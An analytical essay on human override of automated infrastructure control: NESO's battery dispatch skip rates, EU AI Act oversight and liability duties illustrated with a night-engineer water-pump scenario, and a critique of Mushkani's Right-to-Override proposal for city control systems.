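Storage companies had complained about skips well before NESO published any of this. In July 2023 their trade body, the Electricity Storage Network, wrote that skips had cost consumers around £150 million, and blamed outdated computer systems and manual processes, as Energy-Storage.news' *UK* reports. In September 2024 the heads of four battery companies claimed in an open letter that the control room skipped their sites up to 90% of the time in favour of more expensive fossil-fuel plants, according to ESS News' *Battery companies claim UK utility National Grid skips their sites*.

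These claims had some basis. LCP Delta found that the control room had skipped 93% of battery offers in 2023 and 83% in the first seven months of 2024. But those percentages were calculated with an earlier method, and NESO says it lacks the data to apply the present one to any period before December 2024. Nobody can therefore say how much of the drop from 83% to today's figures comes from the change in method.

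NESO called the companies to a meeting that October and made four promises, listed in its *Battery storage*: an updated dispatch algorithm, more control-room staff, new transparency tools, and publication of LCP Delta's definition and report. NESO has since conceded that skip rates were too high and that its decisions lacked transparency.

Comparable figures start from then. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skip rate for all technologies at stage 5 fell from 43% in January 2025 to 31% in January 2026, and stayed between 29% and 31% until May. For batteries, the average fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (ESS News). The battery rate is the share of the batteries' own competitively priced energy that the control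 room passed over. Although this share fell, the amount of skipped battery energy rose during 2026 because more batteries were among the cheapest options.

These improvements do not directly address the 2024 letter. One of its signatories, Zenobē (2025), says the letter was about "constraint skips", which occur when engineers are relieving congestion on the network. NESO removes those actions before calculating the headline rate, and it settled on a separate method for them only in March 2026.

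### When the cheapest choice costs more

The engineers' discretion is also easiest to defend for constraint skips. On a windy day, Scotland may produce more power than the lines to England can carry. If the owner of a Scottish battery plans to discharge it, the cheapest way for NESO to ease the congestion may be to pay the owner to hold back. The battery then stays full, so the owner plans to discharge it later, and NESO has to pay again. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate the extra cost of this loop at £58.2 million to £97.9 million in 2025, compared with about £35 million for a year of energy skips.

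Some engineers therefore pass over the battery and pay a wind farm or power station to cut output instead. This counts as a skip, but it may lower the total bill. Battery companies argue that storing surplus wind power is often cheaper than turning off turbines, as Current±'s *Battery storage developers say ESO not ready to deliver a grid* reports. That holds for a battery with room to charge, but much less for one that is full and keeps trying to discharge.

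Engineers have not handled the problem consistently, and NESO admits that this creates uncertainty for companies in the market. Under one option on its shortlist, engineers would have to turn down generation before storage whenever a region has too much power. This rule would replace their individual judgement and make official some of the skipping that battery owners object to. A variant would still let engineers pay batteries to charge, which addresses the owners' objection better but saves less money. NESO plans to consult on the shortlist from 29 October to 26 November 2026.

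### What causes skips

NESO and its consultants tested 25 possible causes of energy skips and finished work on the main ones in April 2026. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* grades each cause by its effect. As a guide, a strong cause moves the skip rate by more than 2 percentage points and a weak one by less than half a point, but NESO also used correlations and some judgement to set the grades.

| Effect | Suspected causes |
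|---|---|
| Strong | Frequency response; units under contract to provide reserve; dividing units into zones |
| Moderate | OBP; SORT's advice; broken communication links; wind forecasts; keeping capacity free before the evening peak |
| Weak | Individual engineers' decisions; difficult system conditions; most other forecasts; swings in frequency |

Both advisory programs therefore contribute to skips, while individual discretion seems to matter little. When NESO compared engineers anonymously, it found a weak relationship between skips and total experience. The relationship was moderate among engineers with few shifts in the data, but a few unusual days could easily distort that result.

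Human choices still matter. The control room sorts units into zones such as North, South, Wind and Battery to manage the workload and to suit the present algorithm. If engineers meet a need from the North zone, they may pass over a cheaper unit in the Battery zone. NESO classes this as operational discretion, but it results from the organisation's decision to use zones, not from a single engineer's decision on the night. In the data, that one decision looks like thousands of separate ones.

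The analysis also has weaknesses. NESO compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models, enough for some to fit by chance, and its attempt to analyse many causes together was inconclusive. After closer modelling, it downgraded one suspected cause, buying extra reserve, from moderate in January to weak in April. In January NESO also used slow-responding units to help explain why the rate could not fall below about 21%, but in April it found that slow response alone had no measurable relationship with skips, so that floor may be too high.

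The control room has also had no central record of why engineers made each choice, which is a more basic problem. Examining so many decisions directly would be impractical, so in a research project on dispatch, NESO plans to build models that predict instructions and, once they are accurate enough, to look at which factors most influence the predictions. The first phase identified two promising types of model and specified a trial tool. To count overrides properly, the tool would need to store what the software recommended, what the engineer did and, at least for larger departures, a short reason. NESO does plan to log key control-room decisions and the reasons for them.

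### Answering to the regulator

NESO's licence obliges it to operate economically and efficiently. NESO reads this as letting it consider security and the cost over a whole day, rather than requiring it to take the cheapest unit every five minutes. *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026), published in February, announced NESO's target of an average skip rate of 30% for the first half of 2026. The target was modest, because the rate was already 32% in December 2025. The average for January to May was 30.2%. Many in the industry had wanted batteries to have the same rate as fossil-fuel plants, but NESO declined to set separate targets for each technology.

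In its *End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, the energy regulator Ofgem found the fall in skip rates "smaller than anticipated" and uneven across technologies. Ofgem graded NESO's overall performance as having met expectations but its value for money as below them. It also found limited evidence for the savings in balancing costs that NESO claimed.

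Ofgem's assessment comes closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than a published statistic alone would. Ofgem can demand explanations and pass judgement. It publishes its reports partly to put NESO's reputation at stake, and the licence requires NESO to take the assessment into account when it sets senior pay. The sanction is mild, because skips are one of dozens of items, but it falls on managers, who control the zones, the staffing and the software. Penalising individual engineers would make little sense because their measured effect is so weak.

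Ofgem also made NESO commission an independent review of dispatch, which produced 33 recommendations. Some would prepare the control room for AI tools, on the grounds that its complexity "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity".

### Publication or better tools?

NESO credits the fall to better tools, and its own evidence partly supports this. If individual discretion has little effect, engineers who knew outsiders were watching could not have cut the rate by ten points just by trying harder. A full-time battery engineer on every shift and successive OBP upgrades are more plausible explanations. However, NESO is not a neutral judge of its own investments, and Dyke himself says no single change was responsible.

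The timing cannot settle the question because the published series starts in December 2024, just after NESO promised the new algorithm, extra staff and transparency tools, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Some of the tools also depend on the measure itself, such as a monitor that calculates skips in near real time and suggests which units engineers should instruct next to avoid them. NESO could have learned more by giving the monitor to some shifts before others while all used the same version of OBP.

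The most likely explanation is that tools were the main direct cause of the change and that public pressure led NESO to build them when it did. The promises of October 2024 came within weeks of the battery companies' letter. Publication then made the matter harder to drop and gave Ofgem a number to hold NESO to.

Together with automation bias, the live monitor could discourage engineers from departing from software advice when a departure is worthwhile. An engineer who holds a battery back for the evening, as in the £2,000 example, sees the skip rate go up. If engineers used their judgement less as a result, the skip rate would fall, and this would look like progress.

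Later figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. From summer 2026 NESO planned to count only the energy that batteries declare they can deliver, and to exclude units that it has contracted to hold in reserve. These changes make the measure fairer, but they can also lower the rate even if the control room issues the same instructions as before. NESO would have to publish both the old and new versions for a while to show whether the control room has improved.

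## The EU AI Act: who must be able to override, and who answers

Engineers in Great Britain's control room can bypass their dispatch software because their employer chose to allow it. In the European Union, the AI Act will make the ability to override a legal requirement for some of the AI systems that help run roads, water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act became law in 2024, and legislators amended it in July 2026. It requires the provider to build a system that people can override, and the deployer to appoint people with the authority to do so. It has no rule for whose decision prevails when those people and a control room disagree.

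### Which infrastructure systems the rules cover

These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. In infrastructure, an AI system counts only if it is a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

A system can be a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the second criterion covers systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

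*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a definition of "safety function" because legislators feared that the old wording would cover too many systems. Under the amended text, a system that serves only purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance or making a service more efficient, is not a safety component. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by selling a pump controller as an energy saver if a fault in it could leave a hospital without water.

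The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view. They would include only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft dates from May, before the amendment, and it isn't binding. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the same guidelines, shows where the line would fall:

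| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Water | Monitors pressure; predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example given | Robots that patrol a plant and only detect problems |
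| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on load or shutdown | Forecasts demand; warns the control room of likely outages |

The draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. A tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. Yet the European Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III.

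The Commission excludes the outage-warning tool partly because a false warning causes no outage. The greater danger is a missing warning, which human review does not catch, as in the Texas demonstration. The exclusion is reasonable if operators can notice trouble in other ways, as the Commission assumes, but less reasonable once they depend on the tool.

A further condition could exclude many smaller utilities. On the Commission's reading, a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", designated by a national government under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. Two towns could run identical pump software but have different legal protection because only one town's utility is designated. The utility need not tell the software vendor about its designation, so residents may not find out either.

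Most of the Act's requirements also do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety legislation. Article 14 alone would therefore not have given a firefighter control of a driverless taxi or settled the conflict at Überlingen. The Commission must, however, take these requirements into account when it makes new rules under the aviation legislation.

### When the duties begin

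The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including those in infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The Annex III rules were originally due in August 2026, but the technical standards that set out how companies can comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by the time of the update.

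The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This is assessed by type and model, which suggests that later copies of an unchanged product may also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a privately owned utility could keep an old pump controller for decades without the Act's oversight rules applying to it. Since infrastructure equipment lasts a long time, the exemption for older systems may matter more than the 16-month delay.

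### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended provision, lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
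- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 binds the provider. The provider builds some safeguards into the software, where technically feasible, and may leave others to the deployer. The last two abilities that Article 14(4) lists for human overseers correspond to three forms of local override: refusing an instruction, taking manual control and halting the system.

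Which state is safe depends on the equipment. For a water network, it would more likely be a fixed pumping schedule that engineers have already tested than a full shutdown. Switching off every pump might stop a faulty program, but it could also let pressure fall until dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Authority matters because an engineer with an override button may still need a manager's permission to press it. The 2026 amendments weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI generally, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but the amendments did not change the stricter requirement for overseers.

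The Act requires that somebody can override the system, but that person does not have to be local. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so it could give all oversight to a control room 50 kilometres away and none to the engineer beside the pumps.

The Act normally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It has no comparable rule for infrastructure. This is probably sensible, since waiting for a second person could do more harm than a mistaken override.

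### A night engineer and three towns

Suppose a regional water company runs a vendor's pump-control model in three towns that share a reservoir. At 1 am the reservoir holds 900 cubic metres of usable water and gains 200 an hour. Each town's pumps draw 80 an hour, or 240 in total, so the reservoir loses 40 an hour and would last about 22 hours.

Then a water main bursts in one town. The model classifies the fall in pressure as a sensor fault and does not change the pumping. The night engineer knows that the hospital is losing pressure, so she overrides the model and raises her town's pumping to 260 cubic metres an hour. The three towns now draw 420 cubic metres an hour and the reservoir loses 220. It runs dry after 900 ÷ 220 = 4.1 hours, just after 5 am, leaving the other two towns without water when people wake up.

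She was right about the burst but could not see the reservoir. If the control room had agreed a limit of 160 with her, the reservoir would have lost 120 an hour and lasted until 8:30 am, leaving more than three extra hours to repair the main or send tankers.

If the company is a critical entity, the model is high-risk and the vendor first sold it in 2028, the following duties apply.

| Matter | Who is responsible | Source of the duty |
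|---|---|---|
| Making the override possible | Vendor | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Giving the engineer authority | Company, if it assigns oversight to her | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Telling staff and their representatives about the system beforehand | Company | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Keeping automatic logs | Whichever of the two controls them | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 |
| Formally reporting a serious incident | Vendor, after the company alerts it | AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 |
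| Deciding between the engineer and the control room | Company | Its own rules |
| Disciplining the engineer | Company | Employment law and her contract |
| Sharing the cost between vendor and company | Both | Their contract and national law |

If the company had assigned oversight only to the control room, it might have complied with the Act even though the engineer had no authority to intervene. National employment law and the company's own rules would then determine whether her override was a breach of duty or a reasonable emergency measure. The police officer at the junction is in a similar position. The agency that runs the traffic lights does not employ her, so her power to direct traffic comes from national law, whatever oversight the agency has arranged.

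The Act does not require the company to set a rule for whose decision takes precedence, such as a pumping limit for engineers acting alone, but a regulator might consider oversight without one poorly organised.

### Logs and incident reports

The company must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the vendor stores and controls the logs, it has a similar duty. The logs must make it possible to trace how the system operated, but the Act does not expressly require them to record why a person overrode it. They might show that pumping rose to 260 at 1:10 am but contain nothing about the hospital. As with NESO's dispatch data, a short written reason would fill the gap.

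Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report to the authority, 10 if someone has died, and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must take over the provider's reporting duties.

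The night's events may not qualify as a reportable incident, since a few hours without water is disruptive but hardly irreversible. If a patient came to serious harm because the model missed the burst, the incident would clearly count. But if the model had been right, the engineer had misread a gauge, and someone in another town was hurt when the water ran out, the vendor could argue that it had no incident to report because the AI system had worked correctly. The separate directive on critical entities would still require the water company to notify its own authority of a significant disruption, but that authority may not be the body that supervises the software.

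If the engineer had spotted the burst and limited her pumping, there would have been no serious harm and no incident report, even though the model had failed. Article 26 partly covers this case, because the company must suspend the system and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the model as instructed may create a risk to health or safety. But a single misread sensor may not seem serious enough to trigger that duty. The vendor could then sell the faulty model to other water companies, whose engineers might not notice in time. A requirement to report near misses, as aviation has, would cover such cases better.

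The market surveillance authority comes close to a forum in Bovens's sense. It can demand information, investigate and order corrective action. A breach of the provider's or deployer's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies. The Act places these duties on the vendor and the company and gives the engineer none of her own, although people may still blame her as the person nearest to the failure.

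### When the company becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The engineer's override does none of these, because she used the system as the vendor designed it. The company could take on those duties later if, after the burst, it rewrote the model to favour towns with hospitals, or if it controlled the pumps with software that the vendor sold only for forecasting demand.

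The company would then have to carry out the safety assessment, write the technical documentation and make oversight possible for software that another firm built. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the original vendor must help by supplying documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so vendors of general-purpose or forecasting software have an obvious reason to include this term in every contract. A utility that ignores the term could have all of a provider's duties without much of the knowledge it needs to fulfil them.

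### What a town or a resident can do

The Act gives neither towns nor residents the power to override the pump model. Article 14 applies to people whom the deployer assigns, and the deployer is the water company. A town that owns the company can instruct it as its owner, and a government may grant further powers under national water law, but these powers don't depend on the Act. A separate proposal would let cities and civic boards pause such systems.

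The Act gives people outside the company less information about infrastructure than about most other high-risk uses:

- A person who suffers because of certain high-risk decisions, such as a refused loan, can demand an explanation of the AI system's role. Article 86 excludes infrastructure.
- Public bodies and some private firms must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 excludes infrastructure too.
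- Providers register most Annex III systems in an EU database, much of it public. Infrastructure systems go on national registers instead.

These exclusions exist because pumps do not make decisions about individuals as a lender does, and because a public list of the software that controls water supplies would help attackers. But together they leave residents who lost their water at 5 am with few ways of learning what the model did. Any person or organisation, including a town council, can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency is the central body for complaints in Germany. The authority can investigate and restrict a system, but a complaint does not stop the system by itself, and the authority is unlikely to act within a few hours.

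### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act does not establish a right to compensation. An injured resident has to seek it under either product liability law, which is largely uniform across the EU, or national law.

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a resident can claim compensation from the vendor without proving that the vendor was careless. The resident must still show damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A family who fell ill from contaminated water could therefore claim, but a café owner who only lost a morning's trade could not, because the directive excludes purely economic loss. Raw materials also count as products, so the contaminated water might itself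 be defective, which would make the water company liable as its producer.

In such a claim, a court must presume that the product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, unless the vendor disproves this. An override button that did not work would probably breach Article 14, so it could help the resident's case. If a defect and the engineer's action both contributed to the damage, the engineer's action does not reduce what the vendor owes the resident. The vendor can only seek a contribution from the water company afterwards, as far as national law allows.

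The directive and the AI Act start to apply at different times. A vendor that sold the model in March 2027 would be strictly liable for defects under the directive, but the AI Act's oversight duties would not yet apply, and might never apply if the design stayed the same. A resident could still argue that a pump controller without a working override was unsafe, but could not rely on a breach of Article 14 to prove it. Logs may also be deleted before a resident sues, because the minimum period for keeping them is six months, while a resident generally has three years to sue after discovering the damage, its cause and who is liable.

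If the model worked properly and the engineer's override alone emptied the reservoir, there is no defect and the vendor owes nothing. Residents would have to sue the water company under national law. They would usually have to prove negligence, and the outcome could differ between neighbouring countries.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims of this kind easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

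The withdrawal matters less for overrides than for actions the AI takes by itself, because the proposed directive was not meant to cover damage caused when a person assessed the situation and acted, and the AI had only given advice or information. The directive would have helped residents most if the model had drained the reservoir by itself while the company failed to monitor it. Even with the directive, residents harmed by the engineer's decision would have depended mainly on ordinary negligence law.

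### Evidence that required oversight fails

All of this assumes that a person with the authority to override will use it well. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and others required that human input be meaningful.

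Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice and reject good advice. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift responsibility for it to the official at the end of the process. Much of his evidence concerns judgements about individuals, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. An engineer with a pressure gauge gets faster and clearer feedback than a judge, so Green's findings may overstate the problem for water pumps.

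*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The night engineer had power over her town's pumps but not over the reservoir. She had good information about the hospital but none about the other towns. Her self-control at 1 am depended partly on how long she had been on shift. Her intentions seem to have been right, but an engineer who expected blame for every override might have let the model's decision stand.

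The Act deals best with the first two conditions. Article 14 covers the controls and much of the information, and Article 26 covers authority. The Act's references to automation bias and "necessary support" are relevant to self-control, but it sets no limit on shift length or on how many systems one person may oversee. It does even less about intentions, which depend heavily on how the company treats staff whose overrides turn out badly.

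The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, was similarly cautious. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it judged many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems too optimistic. Practitioners have made the same point about the Act. One interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

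### The case for keeping the requirement

Defenders of the requirement can reply that the Act also imposes separate duties on accuracy, robustness, data quality and risk management, and that Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after these. A vendor cannot lawfully sell an unsafe model and rely on the night engineer to catch its mistakes. This answers part of Green's objection, but for infrastructure the vendor generally checks its own compliance, without an outside body confirming that the other safeguards work.

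Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, offers a more qualified defence in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2024). He accepts that human overseers are fallible and argues that institutions should be designed to account for this, for example by having overseers justify their decisions and by reviewing their work. Green proposes a fairly similar remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit both claims to public review.

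The defence is also stronger for some kinds of override than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pump model makes 10,000 decisions a month and 10 of them would cause harm. If the engineer catches 6 of the 10 but wrongly reverses 1% of the good decisions, she makes about 100 unnecessary overrides. If these only waste electricity, oversight is clearly worthwhile. If 5 of the 100 leave a street without water, she has prevented 6 harms and caused 5.

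Oversight is therefore easiest to defend where a mistaken override does little harm, such as when the engineer switches the pumps to a tested fixed schedule. It is riskier for her to replace the model's decisions with her own, as she did with the 260 cubic metres an hour.

Article 14 requires providers to make both possible but does not distinguish how well people do each. Vendors and water companies could measure this by simulating pipe bursts on night shifts and counting how many the engineers catch and how often they make matters worse. The Act requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, so a market surveillance authority could reasonably ask for results of this kind before accepting an oversight arrangement as effective.

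## The Right-to-Override proposal: letting cities and civic boards pause a system

The EU AI Act guarantees the power to override a system only to people its deployer assigns, so residents can complain about the system but cannot stop it. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), Rashid Mushkani of the Université de Montréal and Mila, Quebec's AI institute, proposes giving part of that power to city governments and to boards that include residents. The proposal covers municipal and contracted systems that manage electricity demand, heat and ventilate buildings, or time traffic signals.

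Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that communities should take a meaningful part in developing and governing the AI systems that shape their lives. The override proposal applies this broader argument to systems already running. Mushkani argues that existing laws and standards only partly settle who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a system, on what evidence, and what should run in its place.

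No city appears to have piloted the proposal, and no outside researcher appears to have published a reply to it. The evidence consists of Mushkani's own simulations and some comparable decisions by real cities.

### Who may pause, and for how long

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
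| Municipal pause | Designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service quality has crossed an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | Standing board with community representation | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident may request an override, but only the official or the board can order the two longer kinds of override. An engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. Every override requires a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report afterwards. A board hold also requires a plan to reduce the harm.

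None of these people takes over the system's work. They can only switch it to a safe fallback state that engineers have already checked through drills and simulations:

- **Electricity.** Power cuts rotate among customers, with a cap on how unequal they may be, and clinics and lifts are exempt. A fixed procedure replaces machine learning in deciding which power sources to use.
- **Buildings.** Occupied rooms stay between 20 and 24 °C, and carbon dioxide stays below 1,000 parts per million.
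- **Traffic signals.** A fixed plan gives pedestrians a green light in every cycle and a red of at most 60 seconds. Buses get priority on designated routes.

This limit is the proposal's best feature, because a board member does not need a dispatcher's skill to choose a tested fallback.

Mushkani adds an audit procedure that starts before launch. Engineers run the controller in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions that nobody carries out, while operators and community groups rehearse what they would do if it caused harm. A steering group of city practitioners and community organisations helped choose the monitors and fallbacks, but did not endorse any threshold or supply operating data.

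### How the monitors trigger a pause

The software tracks four kinds of measure. Three are the predicted rate of hazards, the minutes of lost accessibility in a day, and the quality of service. Mushkani's illustrative limits are one hazard per 10,000 hours (about 14 months) and 30 minutes of lost accessibility, while each service has its own quality limit. The fourth measure is the disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else:

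D = ( E[h(g)] / E[b(g)] ) ÷ ( E[h(ḡ)] / E[b(ḡ)] )

Here *g* is the designated group, *ḡ* is everyone else, and *E* denotes an expected value. The harm *h* might be the electricity that customers wanted but did not get, and the baseline *b* might be their total demand. If 6% of the group's demand is unmet, compared with 5% for everyone else, the ratio is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, which is the default threshold for an override.

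The gating algorithm, which decides whether the controller's choice goes ahead, works as follows:

1. The controller proposes an action, and the software calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its limit, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor has crossed its limit, the software works out which of the three levels applies.
4. It logs the evidence, notifies those concerned and switches to the fallback for that level.
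5. It starts a timer, and a review begins.

No person decides anything in these steps, yet the policy text requires an official's decision or a board's resolution for the two longer pauses. A power cut that lasts one evening would be over before a board could meet, so an automatic switch makes sense there, with the board reviewing it later. For traffic signals that have kept pedestrians waiting for months, a vote would add little delay and would let people weigh the evidence first.

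The ratio threshold also needs to be paired with a minimum level of harm. A loss of 0.06% against 0.05% gives the same ratio of 1.2 as 6% against 5%, and if only the designated group loses power, the ratio has no finite value. False alarms also become more likely when a city tracks many groups. If each of 20 groups had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident on a given day, at least one would do so on about 18% of days.

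### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the idea on three invented systems. The first was an electricity grid that ran short of power over 24 hours, simulated in 15-minute steps. It had two groups of customers, one of them "protected" because of medical or accessibility needs. The second was a community centre on a cold day, where older people stayed until 10 pm but the heating schedule lowered the temperature at 8 pm. The third was a four-by-four grid of streets whose signals were set mainly to move as many vehicles as possible.

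| Simulation | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Total unserved energy | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| | Protected customers' share | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| | Other customers' share | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Community centre | Hours of discomfort | 2 | 0 |
| | Energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic signals | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
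| | Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| | Mean deviation from planned bus intervals | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

These results show what happens when one controller replaces another. They do not test officials or boards, who might act late, disagree or misread a monitor. All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as relative effects, not as forecasts for any city.

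#### The power cuts

Mushkani writes that the baseline controller minimised a weighted cost that implicitly disadvantaged the protected group. The ratio of 5.61 therefore results from the design and does not measure how unfair real utilities are. Some bias in real utilities is plausible, since he cites studies that found heavier outage burdens in poorer or otherwise vulnerable communities. He held the total constant at 76.51 MWh to isolate how the cuts were distributed, so the simulation could not have shown any loss of efficiency in that total.

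With the override, the protected group loses a smaller share of its demand than everyone else. Judging by the published figures, the other customers' demand is about three times the protected group's, so equal percentage cuts would have taken about 19 MWh from the protected customers and 57.5 MWh from the rest. The override took nearly 5 MWh less than that from the protected group, and the others' unserved energy more than doubled.

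For the other customers, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45, above the 1.2 threshold. If the city had designated them as a group to monitor, the fallback itself would have triggered an override. A city may have good reason to favour people who depend on medical equipment, but it would then be choosing to give them priority over treating customers equally, and the 1.2 threshold does not reflect that choice.

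#### The heating and the signals

In the simulation, the community centre used 77 kWh more, about 1.1% of its energy use, to keep the older people warm. This seems well worth it. However, the problem arose because a timetable turned the heating down two hours early, and staff corrected it by telling the system that people were still there. This supports giving a caretaker an override, but has little bearing on whether a civic board needs one.

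In the traffic result, the fallback saves the average pedestrian 48.2 seconds and delays the average vehicle by 6.0 seconds. If each vehicle carries one person, total waiting time rises when there are more than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. A city might still prefer the fallback, because a wait of a minute and a half is harder on a frail person than an extra six seconds is on a driver.

The simulated average pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds is also puzzling. If people arrive at random and no red lasts more than 60 seconds, the average wait at one crossing should be at most about 30 seconds. The figure may combine waits at several crossings, or include time when the fallback was not active.

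A more demanding test would have compared the override with a controller that had the same limits built in. Such a controller might match these results without anyone intervening. An override is most valuable for harms that the designers did not foresee, but a monitor can detect only what somebody thought to measure.

### The guarantee and its gap

Mushkani also offers a lemma stating that if the fallback keeps the ratio at or below 1.2 in every time step, the ratio over the whole pause will also be at most 1.2. This guarantees little, because it assumes that the fallback can enforce its own cap, which it may be unable to do if a storm has left only a few circuits to choose from.

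Even where the fallback does enforce the cap, the lemma can fail, because the proof adds up the steps without allowing for groups that use electricity at different times. Suppose a fallback cuts both groups by the same percentage in each period, so that the ratio is always exactly 1.0:

| Period | Cut | Protected demand | Protected loss | Other demand | Other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10% | 10 MWh | 1 MWh | 60 MWh | 6 MWh |
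| Evening | 40% | 30 MWh | 12 MWh | 60 MWh | 24 MWh |
| Total | | 40 MWh | 13 MWh (32.5%) | 120 MWh | 30 MWh (25%) |

Over the whole day, the ratio is 32.5 ÷ 25 = 1.3, which is above the threshold because the protected customers use most of their electricity in the evening, when the cuts are deepest. The lemma does hold if the two groups' demand stays in the same proportion throughout. Otherwise, the fallback would have to apply the cap to running totals instead of to each step.

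### When the central operator objects

Suppose a board puts a city's traffic signals on the fixed plan for 30 days. On the third day, an accident closes a motorway and sends its traffic through the city, and operators in the control room want to switch the adaptive software back on. Mushkani's five policy articles provide no appeal and no way for the operators to end the hold early. They also do not rank the three levels, so it is unclear whether an engineer's judgement of immediate danger outweighs a board's resolution.

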